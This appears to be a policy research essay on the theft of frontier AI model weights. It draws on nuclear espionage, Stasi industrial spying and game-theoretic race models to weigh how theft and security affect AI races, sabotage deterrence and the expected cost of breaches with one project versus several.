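Most of those four years went into producing plutonium. Soviet leaders did not know at first where they would find enough uranium, and they had to shut their first production reactor for a year because of technical problems. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. About half of them were mining or looking for uranium, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe.

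Captured material helped too. In 1945 a Soviet mission to Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. A year is within the range of time that historians credit Fuchs with saving, but the two savings can't be added together because they came at different stages of the work. A stolen design could not have produced a bomb without uranium.

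The Soviet Union also lost time because it distrusted what it had stolen. A British report concluding that an atomic bomb was possible reached Moscow in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and Kurchatov did not see the report for about a year. The German army was also advancing on Moscow at the time. By contrast, someone who steals an AI model can run it to find out whether it works.

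### What the end of the monopoly changed

The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, and the United States gained less from it than either side had expected. The United States had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Fuchs had helped Soviet leaders learn how small the stockpile was. American officials talked about using the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe, but never worked out how. Stalin took a hard line to show that he would not be intimidated, and in 1948 he blockaded Berlin while only the United States had the bomb.

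The United States still led after the Soviet test. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the test raised American anxiety before the Soviet Union had a significant atomic capability. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says the confession definitely influenced Truman's second directive on the subject. The Soviet Union then developed its own hydrogen bomb, and Holloway credits its scientists with doing so independently.

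According to History Today, a delay of six months to two years seems insignificant beside a confrontation that lasted decades. But the timing could have mattered a great deal for the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet atomic test, and some historians think having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the attack. If they are right, delaying the test until 1951 or 1952 might have postponed or prevented the war. Nobody can verify this, and Stalin had other reasons to approve, including the communist victory in China.

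This case only partly supports those who fear theft from a lone leader. The theft ended a monopoly early, as they would predict. But the monopoly would have ended within about three years anyway, and while it lasted, the leader had too few bombs and no plan for using its advantage.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge

Khan worked in the Netherlands for an engineering firm that served URENCO, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a reactor or, if they run longer, material for a bomb. In 1974 Khan helped translate documents on an advanced German centrifuge. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

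The leak came from a civilian company in a country with no nuclear weapons of its own, which fits the argument that a technology escapes through its least protected holder. West Germany had shared its design with its partners, so the design's security came to depend on a Dutch subcontractor.

Pakistan took about ten years to get from the stolen designs to enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and it tested its first weapons in 1998. It bought many of the parts from European companies and reportedly received a bomb design from China. No one has a reliable estimate of how much time Khan saved Pakistan, but it may have been more than the two or three years that spies saved the Soviet Union. Pakistan's other route was plutonium, but France backed out of supplying a plant to extract it in 1978, and Pakistan's first reactor for producing it did not start until 1998. Without the centrifuges, though,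 Pakistan would probably have worked harder on plutonium.

From the 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology to other countries.

| Buyer | Dealings with Khan's network | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 | Built thousands of centrifuges from the design and first enriched uranium in 2006 |
| North Korea | 1990s | Tested its first bomb in 2006 with plutonium it had made separately; showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010 |
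| Libya | From the mid-1990s | Ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, then gave up its programme in 2003 without a working plant |

These sales barely affected the balance among the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them in 1986, and a few Pakistani bombs did not change what either could do to the other. The effect was much larger in South Asia, where a nuclear-armed Pakistan could deter India from using the full strength of its larger army. Both countries had nuclear weapons when they fought at Kargil in 1999.

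This gives some support to both main positions. The great powers lost almost none of their lead, as people who make the argument from substitutes would expect. But none of the existing nuclear powers would have sold Libya a bomb, so having several of them in the world didn't help Libya until a thief offered to sell.

Comparing Fuchs and Khan cannot isolate the effect of the number of holders, because the Soviet Union was a superpower with excellent physicists, while Pakistan was a poor country with little heavy industry. Even if Khan had stolen from a lone nuclear power, Pakistan could not have become that power's equal.

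### East German spying in West Germany

Two nuclear cases are too few to show how much a typical theft achieves. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) uses a much larger record, a database of the East German secret police, the Stasi, that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists what informants in the West sent back between 1970 and 1989. The working paper version (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) counts 189,725 items and explains the method in detail.

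Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords attached to each item, such as "microelectronics", to assign most items to one or more of 16 industries. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the number of workers and the amount of equipment do not explain. They checked whether the productivity gap between West and East narrowed more over three years in industries that had recently received more stolen information relative to their size.

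The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated their analysis using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and then using the drop in information when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both checks gave a larger effect than the main method. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's information, and found no similar pattern.

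The published estimate is that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper, which estimated a smaller effect, put East German productivity in 1989 at about 35 percent of the West German level. Applying the published estimate to that figure, it would have been about 30 percent without the spying. East Germany was still far behind after two decades of highly successful espionage.

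In computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, the gap grew because the West German industry advanced faster than East Germany could copy it. According to the working paper, West German productivity in the industry was 376 percent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without spying, the gap would have been 562 percent.

The spying still cost little for what it achieved. The working paper valued its benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988, while the last head of East German foreign intelligence put his service's yearly operating budget at about 31 million marks in the two German currencies. His figure is hard to verify, but even if the true cost was ten times as high, the benefit was more than 20 times the cost.

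Most of the benefit came from a small number of excellent stolen items. The effect was largest where East Germany was already close to West German productivity. It was about three times as strong in the quarter of the data with the smallest productivity gap as in the next quarter, and too weak to detect in the quarter with the largest gap. East German engineers could presumably make better use of stolen plans in industries they already understood. This supports Greenblatt's view that a more competitive thief absorbs stolen technology faster, and counts against the assumption that the thief furthest behind gains most.

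Spying also reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patents, because industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer of them. In the working paper's simulation of an East Germany without spies, the country does more research of its own, which makes up for about a quarter of what it loses by not spying. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) describes a worse result in the Soviet Union, where stolen technology often led to technical dead ends.

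### What theft costs the victim

Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of East German spying on West German productivity, but the two economies hardly competed for customers. American victims of spying compete with the companies that benefit from it. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) studied 164 publicly known cases, 80 percent of which benefited China. After a successful theft, victims' revenue and research spending each fell by about 40 percent within five years. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the theft itself caused the declines.

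Exports from the targeted American industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports in those industries did not grow on net. Kao and Tadepalli conclude that Chinese companies could not take full advantage of what they stole. However, world exports in those industries fell too. If theft had caused the whole American decline, other exporters would probably have taken some of the lost business, so other causes may explain part of the 60 percent. The known cases may also be unusually serious, since companies and prosecutors have less reason to pursue small ones.

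The losses were heaviest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology can remain valuable for years. AI developers spend heavily on research, and one that replaces its best model every few months should lose less revenue when someone steals a model.

### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons are now so complex that rivals struggle to copy them even with stolen plans. They contrast China with Germany before the First World War. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite modern communications and probably a good deal of stolen information.

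Any country with good shipyards and steelworks could hope to build a battleship of 1906. A stealth fighter has many more parts that must work together, and experienced teams of engineers hold much of the knowledge needed to make them do so. Gilli and Gilli used this argument in The Washington Post to answer the former White House official Richard Clarke, who had warned that China could steal all of America's research and development.

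The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replied that complexity is only part of the explanation, because export controls and intellectual property law also keep countries such as China from getting the parts and processes they need. It added that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, in which even great powers buy advanced technology legally. Khan's career supports this reply. Pakistan could not make every centrifuge part in the 1970s, but it could buy many from the companies that supplied URENCO.

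China has since put its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into large-scale production. Experts disagree about how good it is, but the technology's complexity seems to have delayed China rather than stopped it.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Fuchs and Khan stole instructions, which the Soviet Union took four years to turn into something usable and Pakistan about ten. Model weights, by contrast, are the finished product. The complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe is already in the file, and a copy reproduces all of it. Stealing weights is therefore closer to obtaining the duplicate Los Alamos bombs that Aschenbrenner imagines than to what Fuchs did. There is no good historical example of a rival obtaining a decisive weapon ready-made and being able to copy it at will.

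This makes the historical cases a poor guide to how quickly a thief could benefit. They are a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets, which, like a centrifuge design, help only those who can build with them. The East German evidence suggests that such secrets would help a strong laboratory much more than a weak one, and that a few of them would provide most of the benefit.

Chips are roughly what uranium and plutonium were for the bomb, because a thief needs them and cannot copy them. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Within a year the Soviet Union had found large deposits in its zone of Germany. A shortage of chips should be harder to escape, because a country cannot mine them. Advanced chips are among the most complex products ever made, so Gilli and Gilli's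 argument applies much better to them than to weights.

A country with only half the plutonium it needs for a bomb cannot build one, but a thief with few chips can still run some copies of the stolen model.

AI models lose their value much faster than bombs. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 copied a 1945 design and could destroy a city just as well as it could have four years earlier, but few rivals would want a four-year-old AI model. If a thief took as long to use stolen weights as the Soviet Union took to use Fuchs's information, the theft would be pointless. East Germany's experience in electronics is probably the closest match, because it had to keep stealing technology just to avoid falling further behind.

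The harm from misuse of a stolen model may not fade as quickly. Companies repair the software flaws that an old model can find, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2030.

East German industry patented less when its spies did well, and a laboratory that steals an AI model might similarly stop trying to build its own. But if the model can do research, it could instead speed up the laboratory's work by contributing to it directly, which stolen plans could not do. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, compares AI's present situation to the years after Hiroshima, when secrets leaked from the leading laboratories and a lack of computing power held back research. The comparison is limited because a bomb could not help design its successor, as an AI model might.

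Stolen weights differ most from Khan's centrifuge technology in how easily they could be resold and used. Libya bought centrifuge parts for years and never got a working plant. A buyer of stolen weights would need only chips and some competent engineers, and the seller could supply any number of customers without manufacturing anything. The slow spread of Khan's centrifuges is therefore weak evidence that stolen models would spread slowly.

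## Whether the prospect of theft restrains a race or speeds it up

A company or government that expects thieves to copy its best model may change its plans long before they succeed. It may spend less on reaching the frontier first, because the advantage wouldn't last, or it may hurry because it can't count on keeping its lead.

### Why a lead that others can steal may be worth less

In the forum post *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan compares two imaginary worlds. In one, anyone can easily steal any trained model, so training one brings no profit or military advantage. Artificial general intelligence would then appear only if a rich group funded it as a gift to everyone. In the other world, theft is impossible, and the first company or country to build such an AI could dominate the rest, so everyone has a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies between these extremes, and Jordan argues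 that small improvements in security make racing more attractive.

The prospect of theft also makes losing the race less frightening. A state that can soon steal a copy of the winner's model won't face a rival's monopoly for long, so it has less reason to take risks to come first.

For a company, the argument is about profit. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion and earns $1 billion a month until someone else offers an equal one. With a lead of 18 months, the company makes a profit of $8 billion. If it expects a thief to offer a copy after four months, it expects to lose $6 billion, so it doesn't build the model.

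Jordan notes that this reasoning implies nobody would invest heavily while security is this weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building artificial general intelligence. One likely explanation is that the most capable thieves are states, which, as Banerjee argued, are unlikely to take many of the victim's customers.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. The American companies in Kao and Tadepalli's study cut their research after a theft, which supports Jordan's reasoning. But companies that had faced only a failed attempt did not cut theirs, even though they had also learned that someone wanted their technology. They may have concluded that their defences worked.

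The argument fits governments better than companies, because a government may want a lead over one particular rival, and theft by that rival would end that lead. But a government that fears theft can respond by spending more on security rather than less on AI.

Theft might also calm a race by showing each side what the other has. Suppose two countries have equal models, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each speeds up to be safe, sees the other doing the same and speeds up again. A stolen copy would show the country that took it that the other's model is no better than its own.

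Counting an enemy's nuclear warheads can have the same calming effect. But unlike a spy who counts warheads, a thief who copies a model can also use it. A country could instead let its rival question its model through an online service, though the rival would have to trust that this was the country's best model, running at full strength.

### Why a stolen lead may speed up the race

In the opposing argument, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast. It does so for commercial reasons, and the risk of theft does not deter it. China steals the model almost at once. The US government then secures the company so that nobody can steal its later models, but China's research is already much faster, so the United States hurries to build AI far beyond human ability to stay ahead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, too, the theft leads the White House to plan a takeover of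 other companies' data centres. Strong security before the theft would have given the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful.

A hypothetical example shows how a theft can use up that time. Suppose the leader needs two more generations of models to reach superintelligence, and each takes four months at full speed. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips would need about 20 months for each generation, or 40 months in all. The leader needs only eight months, so it could apparently slow down a lot and still finish first.

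But nobody can predict research that precisely, and the leader may fear that a rival that stole its model could finish in as little as five months. If the rival had to build the first model itself, it would need at least another 12 months. The leader would then have at least 17 months instead of five, and could spend half its computing power on safety and negotiate with its rival.

In this example, the theft leads to a race only because the leader plans for the worst case. If the leader planned for its best estimate instead, it would still have 32 months to spare.

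The two arguments make different assumptions about when strong security will arrive. The prospect of theft discourages investment only if people expect models to remain easy to steal. If they expect strong security in two years, they have a reason to race now so that they are ahead when it arrives. People who want security early assume that a government will eventually impose it, so for them the choice is whether it comes before or after the most damaging theft.

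The arguments also depend on what the leader would do with its lead.

| When strong security arrives | If the leader would use its lead to slow down | If the leader would race anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Not before superintelligence | Less incentive to race, but little time for caution | Less incentive to race, and no caution to lose |
| After a rival steals a model that speeds up research | More incentive to race, just after the leader has lost its time for caution | More incentive to race, with a rival close behind |
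| Before anyone builds such a model | The most time for caution | The largest prize for winning, and no caution to slow the race |

Adding security just after the theft looks bad whatever the leader would have done, because it makes winning valuable again when the rival has already caught up.

A developer that leaves security late might have to stop work while it improves its defences, which could be one advantage of late security. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was partly to improve its defences, but it came before the company trained its next model. A pause may be more useful after training, when researchers can study the model that worries them.

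### A lone leader and close competitors

Both arguments are strongest when one project leads, because a theft then saves the thief far more time, as the earlier worked example showed. Weak security could do the most to discourage a lone leader from racing, since a leader that expected a theft would also expect to lose its advantage soon. It could also take away the most time for caution, because a lone leader is the developer most able to pause for several months and stay ahead.

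Which effect is larger may depend on when the leader starts to worry about theft. If it worries before paying for the model, it may decide not to build one. Once the model exists, the money is already spent and the leader has a monopoly to defend, so fear of theft can no longer prevent the expense but can still make the leader hurry.

Competitors of similar strength already expect others to match them, so the risk of theft among them should change their plans much less than it would change a clear leader's. American companies kept building new frontier models in 2026 even though their leads over one another were short. If short leads are enough to attract investment, the prospect of theft may not discourage it much.

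These companies may still collectively have a long lead over a foreign state. But no single company owns that lead, so the risk of losing it to theft gives none of them a commercial reason to spend less. Their government might care a great deal about losing it. If a foreign state caught up by stealing from one company, the government might push all of them to go faster.

### What formal models of races find

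Several researchers have used game theory to study how closeness between rivals and information affect a race. Their models cover rivals' choices of speed and safety but usually don't include theft.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

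A successful team gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

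*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.5 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1 before the teams choose, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent. This supports the case for strong security before a theft.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

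| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With these numbers, spying that reveals each team's capability makes a race between two teams more dangerous but hardly affects a race among five. The five-team race is already very dangerous because so many rivals are trying to win.

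The highest score always wins in that model, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two states sometimes win. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k₁* − *k₂*))).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small advantage matters. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins about 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.

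They also find that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but may sacrifice safety to win if they learn they are close. The race is usually safer when espionage or openness reveals both states' capabilities than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, revealing both states' capabilities makes the race more dangerous when *m* is above 6. When *m* is 6, a state with an advantage equal to a tenth of the full range of capabilities would win about 70 percent of the time.

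This suggests that a spy who reports on a model can have a very different effect from a thief who copies it. When one project is far ahead, an accurate report may show its rival that cutting corners would not be enough to catch up. A stolen copy brings the two close together, which gives both more reason to cut corners. When many developers are already close, an accurate report may be enough to intensify the race, and a stolen copy changes less than it would if one project were far ahead.

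Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. A loser that stole the weights of a powerful model could increase this danger by running it with fewer precautions.

The Cold War missile race shows how much beliefs about a rival can matter. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union only four. Better spying might have prevented some of this rush, but learning the truth did not stop the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

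Neither model can test whether fear of theft discourages investment, because both set each side's capability at random before the race begins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by varying both the value of winning and the gap between two states. In its model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

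Two states can agree to pause more easily when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, but they are more likely to race when the gap between them is smaller. Theft could have both effects, because it makes a lead worth less to the winner and brings the rival closer. Roussel and colleagues don't model theft, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be stronger.

Close rivals do not always race in formal models where they can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the better firm's AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits.

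When that risk is high, two equal firms can both pause until safety research catches up, provided they are not too far ahead of it. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. A theft that made the firms equal might therefore help them stop. When the risk is low, equal firms keep racing, so the theft would not help them stop.

Secrecy makes a joint pause harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its best model, it can break the agreement and build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms need to be open about their internal models. Spying might provide some of the same information, though less reliably. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that poor monitoring can keep a race going when each firm would stop only if its rival did.

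Strong security might make a state less careful by keeping it behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices varied with their position in the race rather than with the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If governments behaved similarly, preventing a trailing state from stealing a model could make its own research more dangerous.

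But a theft could also give a trailing state its first chance to use a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a trailing state which is weak, or only moderately hostile, uses such a technology only if it catches up with the leader. Strong security might therefore prevent dangerous use by keeping such a state behind.

### Whether a rival that cannot steal would sabotage

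A trailing state can try to slow the leader instead of copying its model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. States threaten to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI before it succeeds. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes the possible methods as cyberattacks on data centres and even physical attacks on computing and energy infrastructure.

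The proposal assumes that losing the race could be intolerable. Wildeford summarizes the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, writing that the first state with superintelligence might gain an advantage that even a country with nuclear weapons could not resist. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained such an advantage.

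If that is right, a state that can steal the leading model has less reason to attack the project. Theft gives it the capability, may remain secret and is less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre. Strong security could remove this option and leave the state to choose between falling behind and sabotaging the project. The leader might then hold back for fear of sabotage, even though it no longer feared theft.

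However, better security would not lead every would-be thief to try sabotage instead. Some of the defences that stop an intruder from copying weights also stop the intruder from corrupting them. These defences would do little against a missile or an attack on a power station, but such attacks are much more dangerous for the attacker, and a state might decide that the risk of retaliation was too high.

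Sabotage can still be useful after a theft. A thief with few chips may catch up briefly and then fall behind again, as in the earlier calculation, so it could still have reason to damage the victim's data centres. The victim might also use sabotage to stop the thief from running the stolen copy.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether a state could see that a rival was getting close to superintelligence. The article notes that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on preventive sabotage. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so its timing matters much more.

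Spies inside a leading company could help a foreign government judge when to attack the company's project. If better security kept them out, the government would know less about the company's progress and might attack a project that was no threat, or wait until a dangerous one had already succeeded. Security against theft could therefore make deterrence less stable unless the two sides had another way to check each other's work.

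A lone leader is an easier target for sabotage than several developers with comparable models. Damaging its data centres could delay the world's best AI for as long as repairs took. If ten companies had comparable models, a saboteur would have to stop all ten to cause the same delay, while a thief would need to rob only one. So if strong security made theft impossible everywhere, a trailing state would gain more from sabotage when one project led than when many held comparable models. But if the ten companies relied on the same supplier, a saboteur could slow many of them at once, for example by attacking TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan.

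## The expected cost of breaches with one project and with several

Several projects give thieves more targets than one does, so a fair comparison has to account for both the chance of a theft and the harm it would do. With several projects there may be more thefts, each doing less damage to any project's lead. A lone project might be better protected, but it might also attract stronger attackers.

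### Whether a single project would be harder to rob

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They ask what would happen if the US government merged all American projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or shut down all but the leading one.

They think a single project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for defence than any one company has, and access to the government's best protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. They conclude that the net effect on the chance of theft is unclear.

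They are a little more confident about who the thieves would be. Better security would put the weights out of reach of many criminals and weaker states. But China is one of the most capable attackers, and a merger could give it a stronger motive to steal them. Centralizing is therefore more likely to reduce proliferation (the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors) than to reduce theft by China.

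Several readers of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* challenged this reasoning when the note appeared on a forum. One objected that harder theft would take more effort from China too, which should discourage it. The authors agreed that this was true, all else being equal, but replied that the added difficulty would deter China less than it would deter others, because China is more competent and already had more to gain. A merger might also convince China that it could not win the race without stealing.

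The reply explains why China might be harder to deter than a criminal gang, but it doesn't show or claim that China would succeed as often against a better-protected project.

Another reader said the comparison should hold capability fixed. A single project might build a given model sooner, but the model would be just as valuable to a thief whoever built it, and the single project would guard it better. The authors replied that the merger itself would make China try harder to steal the same model. If the US government put everything into one project, China would have more reason to believe that AI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate.

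That answer applies only when a government orders a merger. A company that pulled far ahead of its competitors on its own would not send that signal, though its long lead would still make its weights unusually valuable.

One reader also argued that a single project with the same total resources would have one set of software to check instead of three. The authors, however, imagined a larger project. Three laboratories with 100 employees each might become a national effort with 1,000, which would give spies more than three times as many people they could try to recruit.

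Another objection was that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One author replied that the weakest may still be secure enough, and expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5. If so, the number of projects would matter much less, because thieves would rarely succeed against any of them.

Theft is only one part of Forethought's comparison. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would be harmful overall because it would concentrate too much power, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

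### Putting chance and harm together

Aaron Scher, who commented on the same post, illustrated the danger of having several targets with numbers he described as made up. He supposed that hackers had a 50 percent chance of stealing a lone project's weights. With three companies to attack, they might divide their effort and have only a 33 percent chance against each, but the chance that at least one company lost its weights would be 70 percent.

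The calculation works for any number of projects. Let *p* be the chance that thieves breach a given project in a year, and let *N* be the number of projects. Each project escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If breaches are independent, so that a breach of one project makes a breach of another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

To get from this chance to an expected cost, let *L* be the lead loss from each theft and *M* the misuse loss from the first. Misuse loss counts only once, because after the first leak criminals already have the capability. The expected cost for the year is

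*N* × *p* × *L* + *M* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ).

The example below uses invented numbers in arbitrary units and is not a forecast. It assumes that every project has the same security and that a theft from the lone project causes much more lead loss than a theft from one of five. The difference is similar to that in the earlier calculation, where a theft saved the thief 20.4 months in the concentrated world and 3.3 months in the diffused one.

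| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of breaching each project | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one breach | 10% | 41% |
| Lead loss per theft | 100 | 15 |
| Misuse loss from the first theft | 50 | 50 |
| Expected lead loss | 10 | 7.5 |
| Expected misuse loss | 5 | 20.5 |
| Expected total | 15 | 28 |

With these numbers, the expected cost of theft is almost twice as high with five projects as with one. The whole difference comes from misuse, since the expected cost of lead loss alone is higher with one project (10) than with five (7.5).

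Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about which world is safer from theft, if one worries mainly about losing a race and the other mainly about criminals.

The first leak would also come sooner with more projects. On average, thieves would take 10 years to breach the lone project and about two and a half years to breach the first of the five. Over a decade, the chance of at least one breach would be 65 percent for the lone project and more than 99 percent for the five. If a dangerous capability stays dangerous for decades, limiting it to one project mostly delays the first leak.

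### Which assumptions matter

The two totals are equal if the misuse loss is about 8 instead of 50. If the loss is smaller than that, the total is lower with five projects. The loss might be that small for a model that helps people write fraudulent emails, but it would be far larger for one that helps them make a biological weapon.

The expected costs are also equal if the lone project's yearly chance of a breach is about 19 percent, nearly twice the chance for each of the five, which stays at 10 percent. Above that level, the lone project has the higher expected cost. If Hadshar and Davidson are right that it would be better protected, its chance of a breach could be that high only if it faced much stronger attacks.

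Other changes move the totals further.

| Assumption | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 | 28 |
| In the diffused world, an open-weight model already supplies the dangerous capability | 15 | 7.5 |
| In the diffused world, a leak does a quarter as much misuse harm, because an open-weight model soon catches up | 15 | 12.6 |
| Thieves divide their effort, so each of the five has a 2% chance of a breach | 15 | 6.3 |
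| The thief is a state far behind all five, so the first theft does a lead loss of 100 and later ones add nothing | 15 | 61.4 |

The original example probably overstates the cost of leaks in the diffused world, because it assigns a leak the same misuse loss in both worlds. If one project were far ahead, criminals would otherwise wait much longer for a free substitute, so a leak would do more harm. With five projects, the total expected cost falls below 15 once a leak does less than about 18 units of misuse harm, a little over a third of the harm it does in the concentrated world.

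How thieves divide their effort could matter just as much. The formula assumes that they attack each of five projects as hard as they would attack one. A criminal group with enough people for only one operation can't do that, and it has no reason to attack a second project once it has what it wants. A leading state has far more people and money and could probably attack all five at once, but it may have only a few teams capable of a top-priority operation.

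The last row of the table applies to China if all five projects are American and China is far behind them. China then has five chances to steal the same long lead, so the expected loss of both kinds is much higher than with one project.

The comparison depends heavily on the size of the losses. Scher assumed that a theft from any of the companies would be about as bad as a theft from the lone project. On that assumption, three companies are clearly worse, because the chance of a theft is 70 percent with them and 50 percent with the lone project. With the losses in the original example, the expected loss is about 50 for the three companies and 75 for the lone project, because each theft from the companies gives away much less of a lead, which more than offsets the higher chance of theft.

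The expected cost of breaches is also lower with five projects than with one if security is so poor that each project's yearly chance of a breach exceeds about 66 percent. At that level, the chance of at least one leak from the five is already almost 100 percent and can hardly rise, while the lone project's risk keeps growing as security worsens.

### When projects share suppliers

The formula also assumes that breaches are independent, but separate companies can share the same weakness. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that AI companies often use some of the same software, such as Kubernetes, a program that manages work across many computers. He says Kubernetes introduces various security risks. Companies may also buy the same chips or rent space from the same cloud provider, and intruders reached Fireworks AI through a cloud provider in October.

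Suppose each of five projects still has a 10 percent yearly chance of a breach, but part of that chance comes from a supplier they all use. A flaw in the supplier's product exposes all five at once, and thieves exploit it at each one.

| Source of each project's 10% risk | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that thieves breach all five | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from separate weaknesses | 41% | 0.001% | 28 |
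| Half from the shared supplier | 28% | 5% | 21 |
| All from the shared supplier | 10% | 10% | 12.5 |

The expected cost falls as the shared part of the risk grows, because more of the thefts happen in the same year. The average number of thefts stays the same, and most years have none. Misuse loss counts only once, so five thefts in the same year cause no more of it than one. If the supplier is the only source of risk, the expected cost is slightly lower with five projects than with one.

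This doesn't make shared suppliers good protection. The table holds each project's total risk at 10 percent, but a new supplier may add a way in without closing an old one. If a shared supplier adds a 5 percent chance of a common breach to the original risks, the expected cost rises from 28 to about 33. Attackers also have more reason to search for a flaw that gives them access to five companies than to just one.

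Sharing can bring advantages too. According to an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue, experts have long argued over whether computers are safer when they are all alike or all different. Identical machines are easier to manage, so their owners may be able to look after all of them properly, but they are more likely to fail together.

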